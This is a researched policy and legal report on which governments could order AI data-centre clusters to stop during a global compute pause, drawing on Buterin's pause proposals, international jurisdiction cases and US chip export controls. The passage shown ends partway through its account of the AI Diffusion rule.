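# Jurisdiction over AI Compute: Where the Chips Are Installed and Who Owns Them

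## The question a compute pause raises: whose order would a data centre obey?

AI compute is the calculating capacity that companies and governments use to train and run AI models. For large models it comes from accelerators, chips designed for AI calculation, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend series. Companies install accelerators by the thousand in data centres, and a group that works as one facility is a cluster. Jurisdiction over AI compute is a government's authority to make rules for these machines and compel the people in charge of them to comply. Governments claim that authority on two main grounds. Territorial jurisdiction covers what is on a state's territory or happens there. Nationality jurisdiction covers a state's own people and companies, wherever they act.

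When a domestic company owns and runs a cluster on home soil, the same government has jurisdiction through both location and ownership. When the company is foreign, two governments have jurisdiction, one on each ground. This becomes a pressing problem if governments ever attempt a compute pause, a temporary and deliberate cut in the AI compute that anyone in the world may use.

### One cluster, four governments

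Suppose a cluster stands in Malaysia. A Singaporean company owns the chips, an American company runs them, and a Chinese company rents them to train its models. This invented case is simpler than real ones, because each firm has a single nationality, no lender has a claim on the hardware, and no other customer shares the machines. But the pattern exists. In *AI #99* (2025), the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz relayed an assessment by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the ultimate customer of data centres in Malaysia and Singapore was often ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. He added that the American cloud company Oracle might therefore lose heavily from new US export rules.

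Who could order the cluster in the simplified case to stop? Malaysia is the host country, the country on whose territory the cluster stands. The other three governments each have a link through a company. The owner is the company that holds title to the chips, the operator is the company that runs them, and the user is the company whose work they do. Each has a home country, meaning the country whose nationality it holds. (A firm may incorporate in one country and keep its ultimate headquarters in another, in which case "home country" is ambiguous until one says which is meant.)

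| Government | Link to the cluster | What it could order | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Host country | Officials enter the site, cut the power or seize the chips | The owner buys new chips for a site elsewhere |
| Singapore | Home country of the owner | The owner ends the lease and demands its chips back | The operator contests the demand in a Malaysian court and keeps running meanwhile |
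| United States | Home country of the operator | The operator shuts the machines down, perhaps remotely | The owner hires an operator from another country |
| China | Home country of the user | The user stops sending work | The operator rents the same chips to somebody else |

Only Malaysia can send officials into the data centre. The right to compel obedience by physical or official acts is called enforcement jurisdiction, and a state may not exercise it on another's territory without consent. The other three governments have to work through people and property within their own reach. An American order would carry weight because the operator's managers live in the United States and the company has assets there that it could lose. Whether the order would stop the machines depends on who holds the passwords and on what the Malaysian government tells the staff on site to do.

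China has the weakest position of the four for enforcing a pause. It can end one company's use of the cluster, but a pause requires the chips to sit idle, and another customer could use the chips that the Chinese company gives up.

The United States may have a second basis for jurisdiction. If the chips contain American technology, Washington can attach conditions that apply wherever the chips are and whoever holds them. Such a rule, called an item-based control, follows the product, so it doesn't fit the territorial map or the map of company nationality very well.

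A worldwide cut also requires a common unit, because clusters contain different chips of different generations. The usual one is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each with 2.5 times the capacity of an H100, counts as 25,000 H100e. The conversion is rough, because how two chips compare can depend on the kind of work, but without it no one could add the capacity of Google chips to that of Huawei chips or calculate what fraction of the total had stopped.

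### Buterin's soft pause

Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, proposed figures for how deep such a cut should be. Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, uses "d/acc" to mean speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves without giving more power to a central authority. He is therefore an unlikely advocate of a global off switch, and he came to the idea after critics from the AI safety community objected to his programme. They told him that it might work over fifty years, but that human-level AI could be three years away and superintelligence another three after that. Speeding up good technology would then take too long, they argued, and somebody would have to slow down the dangerous kind.

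Buterin first proposed legal liability for the people who use, deploy or develop AI. He wrote that if he became convinced the world needed something more "muscular", he would want a standing ability to cut the compute available worldwide by about 90 to 99 percent for one to two years at a critical period. This would buy time, and he thinks a year in "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of complacency.

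A 90 percent cut would leave a tenth of the world's AI compute running, and a 99 percent cut would leave a hundredth. Even the smaller cut requires coverage, the share of world AI compute that the participating governments can reach, of at least 90 percent. Buterin targets hardware because the quality of AI has depended heavily on available compute across several generations of models. He thinks a ten- to hundredfold reduction could determine whether people manage to stop a runaway system.

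He names two kinds of mechanism. The simpler one, which he takes from existing proposals, is to require owners to register their hardware and to verify where it is. These requirements happen to match the two grounds of jurisdiction. A register that names the owner provides the fact needed for a claim based on nationality, and a location check provides the one needed for a claim based on territory.

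The more elaborate mechanism is cryptographic. Manufacturers would fit new industrial-scale AI hardware with a trusted chip that lets it run only if it receives three signatures every week, one from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every device, so nobody could authorise one without authorising all the others. Any of the three bodies could therefore stop all this hardware by withholding its signature. Buterin does not explain how the bodies would be chosen or what would restrain one that abused its veto.

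The pause is "soft" because it would leave consumer devices alone and would settle for 90 to 99 percent coverage, to avoid forcing harsh measures on small countries. This second concession is harder to apply than it looks, because a country with a small population may still host a very large cluster. Whether that country can safely stay outside a pause depends on whether the cluster is counted as the host's or its foreign owner's.

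Buterin contrasts the hardware lock with a shutdown that governments order by law. He expects that governments would exempt their own armed forces from a legal order, and he considers those forces the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. The hardware lock could not exempt them, because all the chips would rely on the same signatures. Mowshowitz does not expect armed forces to succeed in training leading models of their own any time soon, and he sees no reason to assume that they would escape the rules.

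Jurisdiction would still matter even if the lock worked as described. The lock could stop chips in Malaysia and Texas without an official visiting either place, but only chips that have yet to be made would have it. Somebody would still have to order the shutdown of accelerators already in service. For new chips, a government must first require the manufacturer to fit the lock, and Buterin relies on random inspections to verify that it is there. Inspectors need the host country's permission to enter. The lock would therefore reduce the number of orders that governments must give during an emergency, but it would require a good deal of agreement beforehand.

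Buterin has defended it in similar terms. According to a PANews report relayed by Coinlive, a critic told him that cutting 90 to 99 percent of the world's compute was naive without military enforcement, which would clearly not happen. Buterin agreed that the task was daunting, but replied that nearly every proposal for dealing with powerful AI is difficult, and that his is less difficult than other pauses because the hardware enforces it. Under his proposal, governments would make the critical decisions before the dangerous period began. A country that wanted to defect would then have to manufacture new hardware, which takes months of preparation, whereas under an ordinary agreement it could secretly flip a few switches.

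The reply answers the fear of sudden cheating well, but is weaker on the critic's main point, which was about force. A government that refuses to let anyone fit the locks has no need to cheat later, and one with its own chip industry could go on making chips without them. Mowshowitz had a broader complaint. He liked the d/acc programme at the margin, but thought Buterin's aversion to enforced coordination and central authority would keep it from solving the biggest problems.

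### Pausing existing machines and stopping new ones

Buterin returned to the subject in December 2025, when US Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on data centres. According to Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call* (2025), he responded on X that policymakers and engineers should build a pause button able to remove 90 to 99 percent of computing power if the risks grow more acute, rather than slow AI development now.

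By November 2026 Buterin's emphasis had shifted. Frances (2026), in *Crypto Bubble Check*, quotes a post of 8 November in which he defended the movement against new data centres and concluded that "a slowdown in compute hyper-scaling seems quite net good". He argued mostly that a slowdown would sacrifice little. Because algorithms improve, he reasoned, existing data centres will do in four years or sooner what larger ones could have done in two. The world can use the extra time to strengthen its defences against cyberattacks and biological threats, and he thought science would lose much less than a year for each year of slower AI, since other things also limit research. Days earlier, Dobler (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin warnt*, had said that Buterin considered it hopeless to try to slow AI. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and the post deserves more weight because it is in Buterin's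 own words.

A moratorium and a pause button require different kinds of authority. A moratorium stops construction but leaves existing clusters running, and whoever governs the land, even a town, can impose one. Frances reports that in the US elections of 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and a "yes" on 28 of them would limit building. None of these measures needed a foreign government's agreement. A pause button acts on machines that are already running, whose owner, operator and user may all be elsewhere, and a local vote in one country does not affect the supply of compute in the rest of the world. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, contends that the voters wanted a pause on AI itself, and that stopping AI means targeting the chips. If he is right about the chips, the authority to zone land is not enough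 to stop AI.

Buterin has also written about when a halt should begin. Srugim's *הקריאה למאסק וצוקרברג*, a Hebrew news report, describes his idea of "slowdown triggers", conditions the parties define in advance that would set off a temporary stop. His examples include a global pandemic, a sharp rise in unemployment through automation, and signs that people are losing control of the technology. Agreed triggers would determine when to stop, but someone with authority over each cluster would still have to carry out the stop.

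### Who has to be at the table

Suppose that the United States and China agreed on a pause and no other country joined. Such an agreement is not far-fetched. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) presents a scenario by the forecasters of the AI Futures Project that depends on a joint regulatory regime between the two countries. Whether their agreement would stop the cluster in Malaysia depends on what determines jurisdiction. If location decides, it would not, because Malaysia has not signed. If the operator's nationality decides, it would, because the operator is American. If the owner's nationality decides, it would not, because the owner is Singaporean and Singapore has not signed either.

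So a claim that a group of countries "controls" a share of the world's compute means little unless the reader knows which test of control was used. Mixing the tests is worse, because the same chips can be counted twice. Malaysia may count the cluster because it is located there, and the United States may count it because an American firm runs it. Adding the two countries' totals would then overstate how much compute a pause would cover.

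The choice is also political. Relying on company nationality could reduce the number of governments that must agree, if a few countries are home to most of the large owners and operators. But it would also subject host countries to decisions they had no part in making. Buterin has objected to arrangements of that sort. In *d/acc* he criticised the AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States should win a decisive lead and then essentially force China to accept limits on its hardware. Buterin answered that if the world has to limit people, it should limit everyone on an equal footing.

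Buterin made a similar argument against a plan in which safety-minded laboratories would take the lead and then press for a worldwide halt, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026). He suggested physically splitting a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, across several jurisdictions so that no single organisation could easily control them all. Spreading hardware over many territories makes a pause harder to organise, but under this design it would serve as a safeguard.

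Finding out which governments a pause would need takes several steps, and the order matters because the counts depend on the law:

1. Establish which governments have legal authority over a cluster, and what each may do to enforce it.
2. Examine how chip export rules combine a cluster's location with its owner's headquarters.
3. Count the world's AI compute by the country where it stands.
4. Count it again by the nationality of the companies that own and operate it.
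5. Look at the places where US firms run clusters abroad: the Gulf, Malaysia, the Nordic countries and India.
6. Do the same for the capacity that Chinese firms use outside China.
7. Work out who prevails when a host government and a home government give opposite orders.
8. Calculate which countries would have to join for a pause to cover 90 percent of the total, under each test.
9. Judge which parts of a pause can rest on location and which on ownership.

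## Establish which governments have legal authority over a cluster

To stop a cluster, a government needs the power to make a rule that covers it and the power to make somebody obey. International law treats these powers separately. In *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, Ryngaert (2021) defines jurisdiction to prescribe as the authority to make law for people, property or conduct, and jurisdiction to enforce as the authority to compel compliance. Courts and tribunals exercise a third kind, jurisdiction to adjudicate, when they apply the law to a particular person or thing. A government can have jurisdiction to prescribe rules for a cluster in another country without having jurisdiction to enforce them there.

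### The *Lotus* judgment

The leading case on this division arose from a collision in international waters on 2 August 1926 between the French mail steamer *Lotus* and the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt*. The collier sank, and eight Turkish people died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested the French officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, on a charge of manslaughter. A Turkish court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine. France protested that only French courts could try him. The two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, and in 1927 the court decided for Turkey.

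France had argued that Turkey must point to a rule giving it jurisdiction. Turkey replied that it could prosecute unless some rule forbade it. The judges accepted Turkey's approach only for what a state does within its own territory. They held that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless custom or a treaty permits it. Inside its own territory, it may apply its laws to events abroad with "a wide measure of discretion", limited only by specific prohibitions.

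So it mattered where the arrest took place. Turkey enforced its law against a man whose conduct had occurred elsewhere, but it did so in Constantinople, after the *Lotus* had arrived there. Similarly, the United States may forbid an American company to run a cluster in Malaysia and may fine the company in an American court if it disobeys, but it may not send marshals to Malaysia to shut the cluster down.

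Later statements of the law give governments less freedom to make rules than *Lotus* did. The most detailed recent one is the *Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law* by the American Law Institute, a private body that summarizes American law and, in this case, international law too. *The Customary International Law of Jurisdiction in the Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law* (Dodge 2018), by one of the Restatement's reporters, explains it. Under section 407, a state may make rules about something only if it has a "genuine connection" to it. Section 432 keeps the strict half of *Lotus*: a state may not enforce its law on another state's territory without that state's consent.

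The Restatement does not bind any government, and Dodge was defending his own work. But he reports that American and foreign experts, including a judge of the International Court of Justice, reviewed it, and that its sections on prescriptive jurisdiction cite the practice of more than 50 other countries. Ryngaert mainly criticizes it for giving too much weight to American law at the expense of international law.

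### What each ground would allow a government to order

Territory is the simplest basis for jurisdiction. The online casebook H2O reproduces section 408 of the Restatement, which recognises a state's jurisdiction over persons, property and conduct within its territory. Malaysia could therefore order the operator of a cluster within its borders, whatever the owner's nationality, to shut it down, limit the number of chips in use, register the hardware or admit inspectors. It could also order the electricity company to disconnect the site.

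A country can also have a territorial claim over a cluster when none of the chips are there. If engineers in Seattle administer the machines in Malaysia, they are working in the United States, so the US government could forbid them to send software updates or start new jobs, even if their employer were Singaporean. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, whose rules on jurisdiction the Fourth updates, covers conduct that takes place "wholly or in substantial part" within a state. That wording suits remote administration, which takes place partly in each country.

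A territorial link can be too weak to support jurisdiction. Ryngaert doubts that the United States has a genuine connection to a foreign transaction merely because the payment clears in dollars through an American bank. By the same reasoning, a tenant's paying rent in dollars would not alone bring a Malaysian cluster under American authority.

Section 409 provides a separate ground for jurisdiction over conduct abroad that has a substantial effect inside the state. The *Lotus* judges relied on the same idea when they likened a Turkish vessel to Turkish territory and reasoned that the collision had taken effect there. A government could use this ground to forbid a foreign operator from running an AI system that attacks computers in the country's hospitals, and could order the system shut down.

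A pause would be harder to justify under the effects doctrine, because it would aim to stop training that has harmed nobody yet and may never do so. The Restatement (Third) includes conduct intended to have effects in a state's territory, but a company that trains a model doesn't intend a catastrophe. If lawyers nevertheless accepted a risk of global disaster as a sufficient effect, every state could claim authority over every large cluster, since the disaster would reach them all. That might justify a worldwide rule, but it wouldn't help decide which government to rely on for a given cluster.

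Under the Restatement (Third), nationality gives a state authority over the "activities, interests, status, or relations" of its own people and companies abroad. The United States could order an American operator to shut down its machines in Malaysia, cancel a customer's access, withdraw its staff or report what it runs there. It could also order an American manager to stop working for a Singaporean owner, although the owner could then hire a manager who isn't American.

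Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, apply the nationality principle to data centres and describe operators as "jurisdictional hooks" that give a government a legal claim over facilities abroad. They caution that such a claim does not amount to control. A government's ability to restrict a cluster's use depends on its power to enforce, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements.

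Under the protective principle, which the Restatement (Third) also recognises, a state may regulate some of what foreigners do abroad if their actions target its security or one of a few other government interests. A government could forbid a foreign data centre to develop tools for breaking into its military networks, and could arrest the people responsible if they later travelled to its territory, as Turkey arrested Demons. Training a general-purpose model is not directed against any particular state, however, so a government would have to interpret this basis very broadly to cover an ordinary commercial cluster. Richardson and colleagues cite protection, alongside nationality, as a basis for American and Chinese laws that require companies to hand over data wherever they store it.

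The Restatement recognises two more grounds that would do little to support a pause. A state may sometimes act because the victim of an offence is its national, but a pause is meant to take effect before there are victims. Universal jurisdiction lets any state punish offences such as piracy and genocide, but training a large model is not one of them. Item-based control does not fit neatly under any of these grounds.

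More than one government will usually have a valid ground for jurisdiction over a cluster. The Restatement (Third) handled overlapping claims with a test of reasonableness. A state had to weigh its links to the activity against those of other states, and also consider the importance of the regulation and the likelihood of conflict. It was supposed to defer if another state's interest was clearly greater. The Restatement (Fourth) found that states do not consistently apply such a balancing test, so it no longer treats the test as a duty under international law.

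Ryngaert had looked for such practice and found only two supporting decisions, one from a German court in 1982 and one from the US Supreme Court in 2004. The European Union's court had declined to apply the idea in 1988. He still thinks reasonableness limits governments indirectly, through general principles such as proportionality and the ban on abusing a right. But if he and the reporters are right about custom, Malaysia, Singapore, the United States and China may all make rules for the same cluster, and no settled rule of custom requires them to weigh their interests and rank their claims.

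### How a company gets a nationality

Authority over "American companies" is unclear without a clear test for which companies are American. Three tests are possible. The incorporation test assigns a company to the country under whose law it was formed. The seat test assigns it to the country where its management is located. The control test assigns it to the country of whoever owns or directs it, which may mean tracing control through several layers of companies to a parent in another country.

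The International Court of Justice considered all three in *Barcelona Traction*, a case about an electricity business in Catalonia. The parent was a holding company, meaning it existed mainly to own other companies. It was incorporated in Toronto in 1911 and kept its head office there (International Court of Justice, 1970). It operated through Canadian and Spanish subsidiaries. After a Spanish bankruptcy order in 1948, Belgium brought a claim against Spain on behalf of Belgian shareholders, who Belgium said held 88 percent of the shares.

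The International Court of Justice rejected the claim because the company was Canadian. The traditional rule gives the right to protect a company to the state where it is incorporated and has its registered office. The judges acknowledged that some governments also require management, a centre of control or substantial share ownership at home before they will take up a company's case, but found no test of "genuine connection" that states generally accepted. In any case, the company had ties to Canada beyond its incorporation, having held board meetings and kept its accounts and share registers there for decades.

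The Belgian majority made no difference because a company and its shareholders are separate persons in law, and shareholders have no right to the company's assets while it exists. The judges reasoned that if shareholding were the basis for protection, it would be hard to let a state protect an owner of 90 percent but not an owner of one percent. Shares in international companies are also scattered and often change hands, so several governments might bring competing claims.

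*Barcelona Traction* concerned diplomatic protection, a state's right to complain to another state about the treatment of its national. The judges did not decide which state may give a company orders, such as an order to shut down a cluster. They accepted that the law sometimes looks past a company to its owners, which is called lifting the corporate veil, for instance to prevent fraud or the evasion of legal obligations. During the two world wars, governments did this to companies with enemy connections, even companies incorporated under their own law. A government facing what it considered an AI emergency might cite that precedent. But the judges treated lifting the veil as exceptional, and the starting point remains where a company is incorporated.

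### An American cloud company's Malaysian subsidiary

Suppose an American cloud company creates a subsidiary under Malaysian law, with a registered office in Kuala Lumpur. The subsidiary leases the building, employs the technicians and signs contracts with customers. Under the incorporation test, the subsidiary is Malaysian even though its American parent owns every share. If the parent had opened a branch instead, the American company itself would be the operator in Malaysia, because a branch is not a separate company.

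Malaysia can therefore regulate the subsidiary on two grounds, territory and nationality. The United States can claim direct jurisdiction through nationality only if it adopts a control test, which other governments may dispute. It can still order the parent to act, but the parent's ability to comply depends on how it has arranged the business.

If engineers in the United States hold the administrative passwords, the parent can shut the machines down without asking anyone in Malaysia. If the subsidiary's own staff run the cluster, the parent must work through company law, which normally lets a shareholder replace a company's directors and managers. The US government could therefore order the parent to install a board that will shut the machines down. That would take longer, and the new directors would still be running a company subject to Malaysian law.

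Who owns the chips also matters. If the subsidiary owns them, the parent cannot simply collect them, because a shareholder has no right to the company's property. If the parent owns them and leases them to the subsidiary, it may be able to end the lease and demand them back. The United States is then the home country of the chips' owner as well as of the operator's parent.

If Malaysia seized the hardware, the injured company would be Malaysian because it was incorporated there, so the United States would ordinarily have no right to complain on its behalf. Some lawyers have proposed an exception when a company's own state harms it. The International Court of Justice mentioned this theory without endorsing it, since Spain was not Barcelona Traction's national state. It observed that foreign shareholders must instead rely on investment treaties or their own agreements with the host government.

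The same analysis applies to a Chinese company's Singaporean subsidiary, which is Singaporean by incorporation and Chinese by control. For a pause, incorporation is a weak test on its own because companies choose where to incorporate. The judges called Barcelona Traction's incorporation in Canada "an act of free choice". A company that expects a pause can transfer its clusters to a new subsidiary incorporated elsewhere, but moving the whole group's headquarters is harder.

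Studies of compute often classify operators by headquarters, which can make a home government's reach look more direct than it is. Richardson and colleagues did this for 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, using data up to the third quarter of 2024. Projects with American operators made up 48 percent of the total investment value. Some of that share may belong to local subsidiaries, which Washington would have to reach through their parent companies. The American share could also be higher than 48 percent, because the researchers could not identify an operator for 36 percent of the value.

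### The Microsoft Ireland case and the CLOUD Act

The best-known attempt to reach into a foreign data centre through its operator concerned emails. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Microsoft Corp* (2018) recounts how it unfolded:

1. In December 2013, federal agents obtained a warrant requiring Microsoft to disclose the contents of a customer's email account, which they believed drug traffickers were using.
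2. Microsoft found that it stored the contents only in Dublin. It handed over account information that it held in the United States and asked the court to quash the rest of the warrant.
3. The magistrate judge refused. The District Court agreed with him and, at the joint request of the parties, held Microsoft in civil contempt, which allowed the company to appeal.
4. In July 2016 the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ruled for Microsoft. It concluded that Congress had not intended the warrant provisions to apply abroad.
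5. The Supreme Court heard argument on 27 February 2018. On 23 March, before it had decided, Congress passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act.
6. The government obtained a new warrant under the Act, and on 17 April the Supreme Court dismissed the dispute as moot, meaning that there was nothing left to decide.

The Act requires a provider to "preserve, backup, or disclose" customer communications and records in its "possession, custody, or control", whether they are inside or outside the United States. In its motion to end the case, the U.S. Department of Justice (2018) stated that the Act removed Microsoft's only objection, that the first warrant reached impermissibly abroad. The Supreme Court never ruled on that objection.

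The dispute was therefore about what Congress had authorised. American courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. Ryngaert points out that this presumption is about what Congress intended, not the limits of international law. If a statute plainly conflicts with international law, American courts apply the statute, and the United States may have to answer to other countries for the breach. A president who wanted to halt American-run clusters abroad would have a stronger legal case under a statute that mentioned foreign clusters than under one that left a court to infer whether they were covered.

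Dodge thinks that, under international law, a government does not enforce its law abroad when it makes a company at home retrieve something from another country. American courts have long ordered people in the United States to produce information from other countries, and foreign governments have not protested as they would against foreign police work on their soil. Several foreign governments, including Ireland, filed briefs in the Microsoft case, and Dodge considers it conclusive that none of them described the warrant as enforcement on foreign territory.

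A government that wants machines switched off can use the same method. A court orders a company within its reach to act on property that the court could not touch itself. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (First) of the Conflict of Laws* contains an older example that is closer to a shutdown than a request for emails is. A man builds a dam in one state and floods land in another. A court in the flooded state may order him to stop the flooding, even though he can obey only by removing the dam across the border. The example assumes that he received the court papers in the flooded state. The rule covers what courts may order and does not settle what a foreign government must tolerate.

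The Act gives no power to stop a machine. The three actions it can require all concern data, so a shutdown would need new legislation or some other statute. According to SCOTUSblog's *United States v. Microsoft Corp*, the question before the Supreme Court was whether Microsoft had to comply by "making disclosure in the United States". Microsoft could copy the emails and leave the Dublin data centre running as before, whereas a shutdown would take effect in the host country, where customers would lose their computing service and a large investment would sit idle. Ireland's silence over copied emails is therefore poor evidence of how Malaysia would respond to a shutdown.

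The sender of the command would also matter. If an American company shuts down its Malaysian machines because a court in Seattle has threatened it with a fine, the coercion takes place in the United States. If American officials log in and shut the machines down themselves, they come much closer to exercising state power on Malaysian territory, which *Lotus* forbids without permission. Buterin's hardware lock would fall somewhere between the two cases. Nobody would send anything into Malaysia, but the chips there would stop because a body elsewhere had withheld its weekly signature. The *Lotus* judges did not consider coercion by omission, and the host country's advance consent would be the safest legal basis for it.

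Even for data, the host country's law still matters under the CLOUD Act. A&O Shearman's *The Supreme Court Dismisses As Moot Microsoft Case* notes that the Act lets companies challenge a request that creates a conflict between countries' laws. Richardson and colleagues expect that American claims over foreign data centres would likewise require negotiation with the host countries.

### What a pause agreement could borrow from arms-control treaties

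Governments that negotiate a pause can base jurisdiction on both location and nationality, as arms-control treaties already do. Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, which include inspections to verify that nuclear material does not go into bombs. The safeguards apply to material in all peaceful nuclear activities on the state's territory, under its jurisdiction, or under its control anywhere.

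The word "anywhere" prevents a government from escaping the duty by moving its own programme abroad. It would cover a cluster that a government ran for itself in another country. It would less clearly cover a cluster that a private company ran there, because the formula refers to control by the state. Negotiators who copied the formula would have to add that a party controls a foreign cluster if it can give binding orders to the cluster's owner or operator. Otherwise the parties could argue for years about whether the United States "controls" a private company's machines in Malaysia.

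Article VII of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to prohibit people and companies on its territory, or in any other place under its jurisdiction, from doing what the treaty forbids states to do. Each party must also not permit such activity in any place under its control, and must extend its criminal law to cover such activity by its nationals anywhere.

The duty concerning nationals abroad applies only to natural persons (human beings), a gap that would matter a great deal for compute. The duty covers an American chemist who makes a nerve agent overseas, but not an American company that does the same. A pause agreement with the same wording would bind the engineers who run a foreign cluster but not the company that employs them. The company could get around the agreement by hiring engineers from countries outside it.

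A pause agreement could combine the useful parts of both treaties in three duties:

- Each party stops the accelerators on its territory, whoever owns or operates them.
- Each party orders its nationals, including companies, to stop the accelerators that they own or operate anywhere, and to use their control over foreign subsidiaries to the same end.
- Each party consents in advance to a shutdown on its territory when the company in charge is obeying its own government's order under the agreement, and promises not to order the machines back on.

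The duties would overlap, which would help enforcement. If Malaysia and the United States both order a cluster to stop, the operator can obey both, and either government can act if the other is slow. The agreement would need to name its test of corporate nationality, preferably incorporation or ultimate headquarters, whichever covers more companies. The consent clause would also supply the permission that *Lotus* requires, since the judges accepted that a treaty could grant it.

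Only countries that join could give that permission. If Malaysia stayed out, the other governments could still give orders to their own companies, but Malaysia would not have promised to let the machines stay off.

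## See how chip export rules combine location and headquarters

Malaysia's consent would matter less if the United States could make its orders apply to chips wherever they are installed. It already does this to a degree through export controls, which limit what products can go to which foreign buyers. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes these rules and issues licences for the shipments they restrict. The rules are mainly meant to keep advanced chips from China and were not designed for a compute pause. But since 2022 BIS has repeatedly had to choose between controlling chips by where they go and by who receives them, and its rules now use both tests.

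### How American authority follows a chip made in Taiwan

Suppose Nvidia designs an accelerator in California, a Taiwanese foundry manufactures it, and a Taiwanese company builds it into a server and ships it to Malaysia. The chip never enters the United States, yet American export rules apply to it under the foreign direct product rule, the main legal tool of item-based control for chips.

Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* defines a "direct product" as the immediate result of using a particular technology or piece of software. BIS can claim authority over the product if the technology, the software or the factory's essential equipment is American in origin. The product itself may contain no American parts, as Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains. Leading foundries depend on American software and equipment, so the rule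 can also cover accelerators that foreign firms design.

This authority applies at particular moments in a chip's life:

1. Before the first shipment, the exporter checks whether the chip is powerful enough to fall into a controlled category. It then checks the destination, the recipient and the intended use, any of which can trigger the need for a licence.
2. If the recipient sends the chip on to a third country, that is a "reexport", and the same checks apply again.
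3. If the chip stays in Malaysia but passes to a new user or a new use, that is a "transfer (in-country)", which may also need a licence.

The export rules do not list running a chip as a controlled activity. For years BIS advised that selling computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. Cloud companies relied on that advice for nearly twenty years, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Once a chip had lawfully arrived in Malaysia without conditions, the US government therefore had no export rule it could use to switch the chip off. It could deny the owner more chips, which is a serious threat to a growing business but leaves the existing machines running.

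An export licence can carry conditions that last after the chips are shipped. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) replaced a presumption of refusing licences for certain chips to China and Macau with case-by-case review. The conditions include a limit on shipments of a product to China and Macau, which may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers for use in the United States. The buyer must also screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. The limit stops mattering once the chips are shipped, but the screening duty continues for as long as the buyer rents them out. Few chips may have reached China on these terms so far. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* cites an August statement by Nvidia that its revenue from sales to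 Chinese data centres was near zero.

### The headquarters test of October 2023

The first chip controls, issued in October 2022, depended mainly on whether the chips were going to China or Macau. A Chinese company could get around that test by having the chips delivered to a subsidiary elsewhere. In response, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023, extended the controls in two ways.

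BIS extended the rules to dozens more destinations, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Kazakhstan and Vietnam, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). Applications for these destinations would start with a presumption of approval, except for those in Country Group D:5, the American list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

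The other extension, the headquarters test, required exporters to get a licence to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the chips were going. Malaysia and Singapore were not on the 2023 list of destinations, so an exporter could sell 1,000 Nvidia chips to a Singaporean company for a Malaysian site without a licence, but would need a licence to sell the same chips to a Chinese company's Singaporean subsidiary for the building next door.

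BIS looks past the subsidiary's incorporation in Singapore to its parent company. It does this by putting a condition on the product and requiring the seller to find out who the buyer's parent is, so it doesn't have to claim the subsidiary as an American or Chinese national. This makes the headquarters test much easier to apply to purchases than to machines a company already has.

A company's owners can also be in a different country from its headquarters. For example, a company owned mostly by Chinese investors can have its real headquarters in Singapore. In September 2025, BIS adopted an ownership test called the Affiliates Rule, which extends certain restrictions to foreign companies that are at least 50 percent owned by blacklisted parties. Blacklisted parties' stakes are added together, so two such shareholders with 30 and 20 percent are enough. The rule covers only affiliates of parties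 on particular lists, not every Chinese-owned company. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) reports that BIS has suspended it until 10 January 2027, in line with the trade truce between the United States and China.

BIS also responded to complaints about the 2022 controls. Some companies said the rules were so complex that only a few specialists could follow them, which BIS rejected. A member of Congress relayed a constituent's concern that foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap left by American firms. BIS shared some of this concern. Item-based control stops working if buyers can find chips with no American technology in them, because the authority depends on that technology. Others had asked for more notice, but BIS replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile chips. Governments planning a pause would face the same problem if they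 announced a date for restricting chip sales.

### The AI Diffusion rule

In its last days the Biden administration tried to manage the distribution of AI compute across the whole world. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) appeared in the Federal Register on 15 January 2025. It created a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, as Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) describes, and then relaxed it according to where the chips were going and where the recipient had its headquarters. Commentators called the resulting groups of countries tiers:

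- The first tier consisted of the United States and 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and Taiwan. Companies from these countries could receive chips there without individual licences.
- The middle tier took in most of the world, including Malaysia, Singapore, India, Saudi Arabia and several members of the European Union, such as Poland. Buyers there faced licences and national limits on quantity, with exceptions for small orders and approved companies.
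- The third tier was Macau and the D:5 countries, where BIS would normally refuse.

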